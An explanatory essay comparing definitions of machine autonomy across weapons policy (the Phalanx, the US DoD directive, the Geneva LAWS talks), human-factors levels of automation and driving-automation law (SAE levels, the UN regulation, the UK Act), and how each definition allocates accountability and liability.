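# Competing Definitions of Machine Autonomy and Their Consequences for Accountability Rules

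## What a definition of autonomy does inside a rule

Machine autonomy is the capacity of a machine to perform some activity without a person directing it. Engineers, lawyers, weapons negotiators and philosophers would mostly accept that definition, but they disagree about which activity counts, how far removed the person has to be, and whether the machine needs anything resembling understanding. The disagreement has practical effects because the word now appears in military directives, driving law and international negotiating texts, each of which applies to whatever its own definition covers.

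The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy has mounted on its ships since 1980 as a last defence against incoming missiles. The crew can run it in two modes. In manual mode the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode the gun performs every step itself. The US Navy's *MK 15* (2021) lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions the gun performs autonomously. The crew watches from a control panel and can stop it.

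Whether this gun is an autonomous weapon depends on the definition used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, needs nothing more from an operator to "select and engage targets", and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The gun meets this definition in automatic mode. It also appears to meet the similar test in the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which negotiates in Geneva. The negotiators proposed requiring "context appropriate human judgment and control" for weapons that met the test, ThePrint reported in March 2026.

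Engineers who study how people work with machines often use a ten-step scale instead. In the version in Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta's textbook chapter *Automation* (2025), a computer is fully autonomous only at step ten, where it decides everything and ignores the human. The Phalanx sits a few steps lower because a sailor can stop it. If the Geneva negotiators had defined autonomy that way, the requirement of human judgment and control would not cover the Phalanx, even though the gun and its crew would be the same.

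### Automation and autonomy

Automation is easier to define than autonomy. The standard definition, which Hornbæk and colleagues repeat, is a device or system that does, wholly or partly, something a human operator used to do or conceivably could do. This includes power steering, an automatic gearbox, a spell-checker, a model that sets insurance premiums, and the Phalanx in either mode. The definition applies regardless of whether anyone is watching the system, can intervene, or has approved the result. People seldom dispute it for that reason, but this breadth also makes it a poor scope test, the part of a definition that decides which systems a rule covers. A statute on "automated vehicles" that relied on it would cover nearly every car on the road.

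Calling a machine autonomous adds a claim that it is independent, but the word does not specify what the machine is independent of. "Autonomy" comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and the Greeks used it for cities that lived under their own laws. Philosophers later applied it to people who govern their own conduct. These older uses add to the confusion because neither means merely working unattended. The Phalanx works unattended in automatic mode, but it has no laws of its own, because engineers wrote its criteria for what counts as a threat and the crew decides when to let it apply them.

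People who take "autonomy" to mean "self-rule" can make two opposite mistakes. They may conclude that no existing machine qualifies, so a rule on autonomous weapons must concern some future invention and can leave today's arsenals alone. Or they may accept that a weapon is autonomous and infer that it, rather than the people around it, made the decision. People who govern themselves generally answer for what they do, so the word leads us to expect the same of a machine, which cannot do so. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places its obligations on states and individuals, as ThePrint noted in its account of the Geneva talks, so a breach is committed by someone such as a commander and not by a gun.

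### Scope and allocation

A definition of autonomy sets a rule's scope and helps determine who must supervise a system, who must explain what it did, and who pays or goes to prison when it does harm.

The Geneva talks show how much negotiators care about scope. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and paragraph 25 of the group's report characterises the weapons in question. Before the final round, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged governments to keep that paragraph intact, calling it "the foundation for all subsequent provisions" and warning against any reduction in its scope. The concern is justified because a government that dislikes the duties later in the text does not need to contest each one if it can narrow paragraph 25 to exclude its own weapons. In September 2026,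 128 countries agreed on a text, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report published by The Express Tribune.

A rule with uncertain scope can also discourage things it does not regulate. The US directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) describes how some American officials, unsure which systems needed the review, came to treat it as a barrier to developing any autonomous systems.

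A definition of autonomy allocates responsibility less directly. It describes how tasks are divided between a machine and people, and a rule can hold people responsible only for the tasks left to them. The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. After each strike by such a weapon, an investigator can examine the operator's choice. With an autonomous weapon, an operator need not have chosen the particular target, so investigators have to examine the earlier decisions to design the weapon that way, approve it, and switch it on in that place. The department's directive accordingly applies its heavier procedure before the weapon is used. With some exceptions, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must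 approve it again before the forces field it.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) describes a case in which the definition leaves responsibility unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. Because the formation is a specific group, on paper the weapon is semi-autonomous and the commander chose the target. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the drones search the area for individual tanks that may or may not have belonged to the formation. If they then strike unlawfully, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target bears command responsibility. The directive's glossary helps a little, because it excludes a general class or a particular model of tank from counting as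 a specific group, but it does not specify how long a group still counts as one after it disperses.

Classification rarely decides everything. Under the same directive, anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Reclassifying the drones would change who has to approve them in advance, but not that duty.

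### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least three different things, and much of the argument about autonomous machines confuses them. The literature doesn't agree on what "accountability" means either. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations, which found 113 distinct conceptions of the term. It is therefore worth defining these terms before using them.

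Suppose a restaurant cook knowingly serves fish that has stood in a warm kitchen all afternoon, and a customer spends two days in hospital. That night the cook quits and moves abroad. The manager, who was on leave and had trained the staff properly, has to explain the kitchen's practices to a food inspector, who can question the explanation and close the restaurant. The company that owns the restaurant pays the customer's damages, because in many legal systems an employer pays for harm its staff cause in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong.

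The cook bears moral responsibility, which means that blame is fitting whether or not anyone blames the cook. The manager is accountable. The company is liable, which means that it has a legal duty to pay for the harm (in other cases, liability is a duty to undergo punishment). If the cook had owned and run the restaurant alone, one person would have borne all three. That familiar case probably explains why people expect all three to fall on the same person.

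Accountability has the most exact definition of these terms, and it comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist.

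Some scholars dispute the last element because they think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens keeps it, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He uses the word "consequences" because "sanctions" would exclude bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. Transparency by itself does not meet the definition. A restaurant that posts its refrigerator temperatures online informs the public, but no particular body has to read the temperatures, question them or act on them. The same is true of a company that publishes its machine's activity logs.

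Responsibility can also exist where nobody would think of demanding an account. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, in which two strangers on a bus meet, and later marry, because a third passenger did not take the empty seat between them. The third passenger is responsible for the marriage only causally, not morally as the cook is, since praise and blame would both be absurd.

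Cranefield and Oren think that software agents could take part in Bovens's relationship, and they imagine an example from an earthquake-relief operation. A delivery robot arrives hours late, and its human operator asks why. The robot explains that it gave way to a rescue robot, met an obstacle missing from its map, and could not request a new map because a norm ruled that out while the old one was less than a day old. The operator changes the norm for every robot and orders the mapping drones to fly more often, postponing their maintenance. Several drones later fail, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator had not consulted a technician. As the actor in Bovens's relationship, the robot can plausibly supply the explanation and even answer follow-up questions. But while the operator faces a supervisor, the consequence for the robot is a rewritten norm, which is hard to tell apart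 from a repair.

Lawmakers can require a manufacturer to answer to a regulator and to pay for every accident, but they cannot make it blameworthy by passing a law. A rule may therefore ensure that everyone harmed is compensated and still leave people feeling that the wrong party has answered for the harm, or that nobody has.

### Four questions for any definition

Definitions of autonomy differ in what a machine must be independent of. It may be independent of the person at its controls, of a radio link, of the commander who set its mission or, in a much more demanding sense, of its designers' intentions. Most weapons definitions require only the first. The 2012 US definition, which *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* reproduces, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version says only "operator", but little seems to have changed, since the glossary defines an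 operator as a person. In Geneva, the question was how much a human can specify beforehand without taking the weapon outside the definition. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair of the 2026 talks recorded the understanding that there is a difference between personnel themselves determining a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and giving the system a category from which it picks the objects to strike. A weapon that picks targets from a category still falls within the definition.

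Hornbæk and colleagues separate four kinds of function that designers can automate independently: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A definition of autonomy may cover all four or only one or two. Weapons drafters usually focus on the selection and engagement of targets. Under the US directive, a weapon can therefore find, track, identify and prioritise targets, time its own shot and steer itself to impact, and still be semi-autonomous, provided that an operator decides which targets to engage. The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft, even those that fly an entire mission by themselves.

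A definition of autonomy can judge a weapon by its capability, its design purpose or its actual use, and the choice can change how the weapon is classified. Just Security reports that the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and carry out the whole mission cycle by themselves, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. The drones are plausibly autonomous weapons if judged by capability, but semi-autonomous if judged by use. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a system act alone is part of what makes it autonomous. The Geneva chair took the opposite view, saying that the words "is capable of" govern the whole characterisation and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design purpose or primary function.

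American policy combines a test of capability with a test of intended use. A weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets alone, and semi-autonomous if people intend it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A weapon that can select targets alone but is intended to engage only those an operator has selected therefore seems to satisfy both definitions. If weapons were classified by use alone, the Phalanx would enter and leave the autonomous category whenever a sailor changed its mode, and an outside inspector could hardly keep track. A capability test gives a stable answer, but it covers weapons whose owners never use the autonomous function, and it leaves room for dispute about what a software update would make a system capable of.

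Whether a human supervisor takes a system out of the "autonomous" category depends on the definition. On the engineers' scale, supervision does so if "autonomous" means step ten. At step six, the human has a set time to veto an action before the computer goes ahead. That veto may be worth very little when a missile is seconds from the ship, which is one reason negotiators also argue about "meaningful human control", the requirement that people understand and influence a system enough to answer for what it does. Under the US definition, a supervised weapon is still autonomous, but supervision can change the procedure. For example, a supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles does not need the senior officials' review.

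## Autonomy as the share of a task done without a human

Many engineers consider a machine more autonomous the more of a task it does without a human. The ten-step scale they use comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and the arms and sensors on them. No robot of the time could do one-off jobs on the sea floor without human help, so designers had to decide how to split each job between an operator and a computer. An operator might program an arm to take a nut off a bolt and drop it in a box, press a button to start the routine, and get control back at the end. The terms "manual" and "automatic" are too coarse for work like this, because the operator and the computer take turns controlling the arm.

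The steps are called levels of automation. The list below paraphrases the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those |
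| 4 | Suggests one action | Following or ignoring the suggestion |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Waits a set time, then acts | A veto within that time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the human | Learning what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Perhaps nothing |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Nothing |

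The scale combines two measures, the human's power over what happens and how much the human finds out. Up to level 6, each step reduces the human's power. From level 7 to level 9, the computer acts regardless of the human, and the levels differ only in what the human finds out. Both measures matter for accountability in Bovens's sense. A supervisor at level 6 could have prevented a bad action. At level 7, the supervisor can only describe it afterward, and at level 9 may be unable to do even that.

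Almost every machine has a level on the scale, so a rule based on it would need a cut-off. A rule for systems that act without approval would start at level 6. It would cover the Phalanx in automatic mode but not in manual mode, where the gun is at about level 4. A rule for "fully autonomous" systems would start at level 10, where the machine ignores the human, and few buyers would want such a machine.

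### Four functions instead of one

The original levels mostly describe how a human and a computer share a decision. A machine can also do much of the work before the decision, or all of the work after it, so Parasuraman and colleagues proposed a separate level for each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

The textbook chapter *Automation* gives examples of each. A system that swings a radar round to lock on to a target automates some of the information gathering, one that predicts a factory's output from past data automates some of the analysis, and one that plans routes around bad weather automates the choice. The chapter separates analysis from choice because choosing always involves assumptions about costs and values, even if nobody has written them down. A program doesn't need to rank outcomes to work out that two aircraft will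 pass too close. If it also picks which of them must climb, somebody, seldom the person at the controls, has decided how much delay, fuel and risk each aircraft should bear.

A ground-collision warning in an aircraft shows why one number is not enough. The computer measures height and speed and works out, without the pilot's help, whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It then recommends a way to avoid the collision. *Automation* rates that recommendation at level 4, but the pilot does the flying and can ignore it. An automatic avoidance system does the same sensing and analysis but takes control if the pilot fails to act. Its choice of action falls somewhere between level 5 and level 8, depending on how long the pilot has to respond and what the system reports. A hospital infusion pump is almost the opposite of the warning, because it delivers a drug by itself but a doctor examines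 the patient and chooses the rate.

| System | Acquires information | Analyses it | Chooses an action | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision warning | High | High | Level 4 | Low |
| Automatic collision avoidance | High | High | Levels 5–8 | High |
| Infusion pump | Low | Low | Low | High |

One system is clearly more automated than another if it scores at least as high on all four functions and higher on at least one. The avoidance system is therefore more automated than both the warning and the pump. The warning and the pump can't be ranked against each other this way, because each scores higher on at least one function. Averaging their scores would rank one above the other, but only by treating ranks as quantities (level 8 is not twice level 4) and sensing as exactly as important as acting.

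A legislator who writes a rule for "systems above level 5" must therefore also name the task, as drafters of weapons rules do when they specify selecting and engaging targets.

### How well people supervise

Levels 4 to 6 assume that a human can judge what the computer proposes. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades, and their results weaken the case for holding the supervisor accountable.

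*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports the classic experiment. People did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, until the program failed. Those with poor situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was going on and what would happen next, then took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely reason for the poor awareness was a shift from active to passive processing. People watching a program choose a route can look at the answer without working out where the roads lead. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept, and intermediate levels worked best.

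Single experiments of this kind are small and often disagree. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of them, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). "DOA" is the degree of automation, which rises with a higher level, a later function or both. The finding is called the "lumberjack effect" after the idea that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

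Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the designs in each one from least to most automated, ranked the results in the same way, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones. More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average of +0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). It was also associated with lower situation awareness (−0.29).

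The pattern was much stronger in the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice or action. The figures were +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for breakdowns, although the second seems to rest on only two experiments. If the result holds, people cope reasonably well when a computer reports what is happening and much worse when it also chooses the response. The meta-analysis therefore recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failed takeover would be serious. It also casts doubt on the older advice that a medium level of automation is best, since it found no level below which automation was free of drawbacks.

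Ranks show only which design did better, so a regulator cannot use these figures to estimate how much slower or less accurate a supervisor will be. In addition, most of the participants were students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning identified the four experiments whose participants were not students. Only one of these, with air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect from the degree of automation. They concluded that the trade-off might hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that there was little evidence for it in complex work.

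*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. The operators worked through procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make them significantly worse at handling a failure, and their measured awareness improved.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure in the experiment was in the plant, not in the automation. A valve stuck while the computerised procedures kept working, and a working aid should make people better at dealing with a stuck valve. They added that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew what those readings were, that eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal an effect, and that the operators' own ratings of feeling out of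 the loop did fit the trade-off. The point about the valve seems decisive against reading the experiment as a refutation. But it does not show that experts suffer the effect, and Wickens and colleagues accept that how far the effect extends to complex real work is still an open question.

Newer work has narrowed the claim a little. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, put 204 students in charge of a simulated sector of airspace. For half of them, the computer highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths and left the rest to the student. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. In both groups it missed six conflicts out of thirty. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but they resolved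 about as many. The experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it cannot show whether lost awareness caused the delay. A computer that misses a fifth of all conflicts also keeps people alert, so supervisors of more reliable systems might do worse.

The same experiment gives reason for caution about using trust to identify poor supervisors. The group's earlier study found that people reacted more slowly after their trust in the automation rose. In this one, across both versions, people were more likely to catch a conflict the automation had missed when their trust was above their own average, and less likely when they felt tired or overloaded.

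Automation can also affect supervisors' attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, reports that drivers with automation were less aware of their situation than manual drivers when they had turned to another task. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) compared pilots who had full automation with pilots who controlled weapon release after a computer found and identified the target. The pilots who controlled release responded faster on a monitoring task, which is a practical reason, separate from any moral one, to leave that step to a human.

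### Making the supervisor answerable

Suppose a law requires every automated system of a certain kind to have a human supervisor who must watch it, step in when necessary, and answer for the result. A company could comply by installing a level 6 system and giving an employee a veto. The employee would have the authority to prevent harm, but the experiments suggest that people may become less able to use that authority as the machine takes over more of the task. The law would hold the employee responsible because of their job title, even if they could not have prevented the harm.

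How unfair that is depends largely on the time available. A delay of 12.1 seconds hardly matters to a clerk who has until Friday to check a list of rejected loans, but it could matter a great deal to an air traffic controller or the crew of a ship's gun. A sensible rule would depend on whether an attentive person could have understood the problem and acted in time, and would require whoever designed or bought the system to show that this was possible.

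The findings do not excuse every supervisor. Someone who watches films through a shift has chosen to stop paying attention, and blame is fitting. Blame is much less fitting for someone who watched the screen throughout but lost track of what was happening because the design left nothing else to do. In that case, the people who divided up the work have more to explain. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that designers often allocate tasks to the computer or the operator without examining the consequences for users. The results can include avoidable collateral damage and "failures attributed to 'human error'".

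Skills erode too slowly for an experiment lasting an afternoon to capture. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites research on airline pilots whose fine control of the aircraft had deteriorated because they relied on flight-deck automation. A rule that holds pilots accountable for manual landings should therefore also hold airlines accountable for giving them manual practice.

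Automation usually improves routine work, so keeping people in the decision can make the results worse. In the air traffic experiment, the students who made their own decisions raised more false alarms. *Beyond Task Performance* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a task that people shared with a robot. Errors fell with each increase in the robot's support, but people's sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who acts, was strongest at the middle levels. A firm that cares only about accuracy would choose the highest level, and its staff would then feel less agency over work they might have to answer for. A supervisor can be responsible without feeling in charge, but will probably find it harder to accept blame.

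A legislature could still make the supervisor's employer pay for the harm. The evidence counts against blaming the supervisor by default and against treating a supervisor's presence as proof of control.

### Whether to keep the levels

The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy altogether. Its task force had reviewed many department-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and found them counter-productive. A drone may fly itself to a waypoint while a person works its camera, so it operates at several levels at once, and the division of work between person and machine changes during the mission. The task force also thought that levels had led developers to focus on the machine rather than on how people would work with it, which resulted in brittle designs that needed extra staff to keep them running.

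The task force objected largely to misuse. It said Sheridan had offered a vocabulary for describing how a human and a machine were interacting at a given moment, and developers had turned it into a ranking in which a higher level meant a more advanced vehicle. The task force proposed asking which cognitive tasks fall to the operator, the team leader, the commander or the computer, how that changes between phases of a mission, and what disadvantages each allocation creates elsewhere. An investigator would find the answers more useful than a numbered level of autonomy, since they identify who was supposed to be doing what when the harm occurred.

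The task force's definitions would be of little use for deciding which systems a rule covers, because they count any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, which is nearly as broad as the definition of automation. The task force also holds that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, and if that is right, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not cover any weapon.

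Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, took up the board's findings and attacked the idea that autonomy is a single quantity that a machine has more or less of. They distinguish self-sufficiency (the ability to cope without help) from self-directedness (freedom from outside control). A satellite that keeps its own batteries charged and its antenna pointed at Earth, but photographs only what the ground station orders, is self-sufficient but has little self-directedness. A robot vacuum cleaner that picks its own route and regularly gets stuck under the sofa is self-directed but not very self-sufficient.

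The ten levels do not separate self-directedness from self-sufficiency, although the two matter to different parts of a rule. Self-directedness bears on who made a choice, while self-sufficiency affects how often a person will have to intervene, and therefore how many supervisors a system needs and how ready they must be. A machine with a great deal of freedom and little ability to cope is the worrying case, because people will have stopped directing it by the time it needs them. A rule that considered only how much a machine does without a human could treat that machine and a reliable one alike.

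Practitioners have also found levels of automation hard to use. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had begun with rigid definitions of levels and later abandoned them. Pilots can turn on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately and in different combinations, which do not fit a single ranking from low to high. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling at which a speaker asked whether anyone in the room found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

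David Kaber, who defends levels of automation and had tested them experimentally with Endsley, acknowledged the conflicting results. But Jamieson and Skraaning report that he called levels "handy" and argued that designers should keep them until they had something better. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others could address some of Kaber's worries about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning countered that demanding a replacement makes it harder to find one, and that finer levels will not help if the concept itself is at fault.

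The defenders of levels have a reasonable case in design and research. An engineer deciding whether a collision warning system should also take the controls is comparing two versions of one system, and the levels describe the difference well. The critics' own nuclear experiment also compared degrees of automation. A legislator has the harder job of sorting machines that differ on all four functions at once, and has no reason to expect that they can be ranked in a single order. Kaber nevertheless counted one regulated field, driving, as evidence for levels, where the car industry had adopted its own set.

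## Autonomy as a division of roles: driving levels and the law

SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the car industry's levels in January 2014 as J3016. They run from 0, an ordinary car, to 5, a car that can drive itself wherever a person could. The levels rest on a different principle from the ten-step scale, though they look like a shorter version of it. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021) defines each level as one way of dividing the driving between a person and a system. A level 4 feature is not meant to be better or more sophisticated than a level 3 feature, and there are no fractional levels such as 2.5.

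### How the levels are built

The driving task covers what a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users. It excludes deciding where to go and when to leave, so a robotaxi passenger who picks the destination is not driving.

A system is rated above level 0 only if it performs part of the driving task on a sustained basis. Automatic emergency braking intervenes only for a moment, so a car with no other automated feature stays at level 0, even if the braking saves a pedestrian's life. The ordinary definition of automation would include this braking, but SAE International excludes it because the levels describe who has which role in driving, and a momentary intervention does not change those roles.

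The operating domain (SAE International calls it the "operational design domain") is the set of conditions a feature is designed for, such as road types, weather, light, speed and area. The fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave that domain. A person performing the fallback may carry on driving by hand, but a system has to bring the car to a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on.

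| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must be ready | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

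Cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car in front is level 1. If the car also keeps itself in the lane, the combination is level 2. A feature that does all the driving in a motorway traffic jam, but needs a person to take over when the traffic clears, is level 3. A robotaxi that works only in one part of a city and can always park itself when something goes wrong is level 4.

A feature's level is a poor measure of how hard it was to engineer. Driverless airport shuttles on closed tracks have been level 4 for decades, whereas a level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather has to handle far more. SAE International acknowledges that the division of roles and the operating domain are independent, and that it combined them in one set of numbers for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 has to give both its level and its operating domain. A statute that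 mentions only the level leaves open whether the car may use the feature in fog.

Levels also apply to individual features, not whole cars. One car might offer level 1 cruise control, a level 2 motorway assistant, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 parking, and the driver can switch all of them off. After a crash, an investigator must first find out which feature, if any, was on.

### What the person has to do at levels 2 and 3

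A level 2 car and a level 3 car may look the same from the next lane, because both steer, brake and accelerate by themselves. They differ in what the person in the driver's seat must do. At level 2 that person is still the driver and has to watch the road continually, because there are events the system cannot recognise or respond to. At level 3 the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who may stop watching but must respond when the system prompts them to intervene. They must also notice an obvious mechanical fault, such as a broken suspension, without a prompt.

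After a level 3 system alerts the person to take over, it must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds. A level 4 system may also alert the person to resume driving, perhaps because the motorway is about to end. If the person is asleep, the level 4 car stops safely by itself. A level 3 car may also be able to do this on some roads, but its maker does not guarantee it.

In September 2026, SAE International revised its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* and changed the short descriptions of the levels. The old names for levels 2 to 4 were "partial", "conditional" and "high" driving automation, which sound like amounts of machine capability. The new descriptions of levels 1 and 2 include continual supervision by the driver, and the one for level 3 includes the requirement that a human drive after an alert or an evident malfunction. The formal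 definitions are separate from these descriptions, but the change puts the person's duty where a car buyer might see it.

The duty depends on what the manufacturer intended. The 2021 edition of SAE International's taxonomy describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured", because no practical set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the feature and what it instructs users to do. Poor performance does not change the level. A person who falls asleep while a level 3 feature is driving is still the fallback-ready user, and a level 4 feature in a test car is still level 4 even if a test driver has to supervise it constantly.

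This makes sense for explaining a car to its buyer, who needs to know what the maker expects of them, but it is a weak test for deciding which cars a law should cover. Suppose two manufacturers install equally capable motorway features. One labels its feature level 3 and accepts that customers will look away. The other labels its feature level 2 and, by telling customers in the owner's manual to keep watching, leaves that duty with them.

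Outsiders can still use SAE International's definitions to dispute a label. Under those definitions, a feature labeled level 4 is really level 3 if it sometimes needs a remote worker to perform the fallback. But the standard imposes no requirements, and SAE International describes it as technical rather than legal, so a legislature that wants to stop companies from choosing their own duties has to add its own test.

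### Why SAE International avoids "autonomous"

SAE International lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms. Robotics researchers had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but its meaning later broadened until it meant little more than "automated". Some people now reserve it for level 5, others apply it to every level, and some American state laws use it for roughly level 3 and above.

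The stretched meaning of "autonomous" also hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help. If a car needs data from other vehicles or from a control centre for an important function, SAE International would call it cooperative rather than autonomous. Many vehicles that newspapers call autonomous might not qualify by that standard. The last objection is that autonomy in law means self-government, which neither a driving system nor the Phalanx has.

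SAE International also discourages "self-driving", which can describe a car with nobody in it or one that merely steers itself, and avoids "control", which has several legal meanings that differ from the engineering one. Britain's statute nevertheless uses both terms, along with "autonomously", which it defines carefully.

### The UN regulation

Some regulators adopt the levels directly. China has published its first mandatory national safety standard for automated driving, and TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) reports that it applies to systems at levels 3 and 4.

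The United Nations draws its boundary in the same place, with separate regulations for systems that require the driver to watch the road and systems that allow the driver to look away. Assisted driving falls under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024. In June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva voted for a regulation on automated driving systems, SAE International's term for levels 3 to 5. The new rules do not cover assisted systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report.

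The new regulation places most of its requirements on the manufacturer. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life, evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, continuous monitoring after sale, and an in-vehicle recorder for safety-relevant data. The driving system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

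This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, with the approval authority as the forum and a refused approval as the consequence. It also partly addresses the problem of self-assigned levels, since a company that claims its customers may look away now has to justify the claim. A company that keeps its feature at level 2 avoids these demands but must meet those for assisted driving.

The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties to a 1958 agreement on vehicle standards object within six months, so the earliest it can take effect is the end of January 2027. Under that agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not members, and voted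 to add the same rules to a 1998 agreement that has no provision for accepting other countries' approvals.

The car itself is still not legally a driver. Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles*, a comparison of legal terms, points out that the UN rules define a driver as a user, and therefore a human, who performs at least part of the driving task. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. An amendment now treats that requirement as met while a compliant system is driving, but it does not make the system or anyone else the driver, so national law has to decide who takes over the driver's duties.

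### The British and German answers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a two-part self-driving test instead of SAE levels. The manufacturer must have designed or adapted the vehicle so that a feature can drive it autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The design intention still matters, as it does for SAE International, but the government also checks capability before it authorises the vehicle, so a manufacturer cannot obtain the status just by choosing a label.

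The Act then divides the driver's duties. Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers to the regulator for how the vehicle drives and can face fines or lose the authorisation. If the feature needs someone on board who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for offences arising from how the vehicle drives, such as speeding or running a red light, but keeps other duties, including having insurance and staying fit to drive. The immunity ends if the vehicle asks the user-in-charge to take over and the time allowed runs out. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the vehicle.

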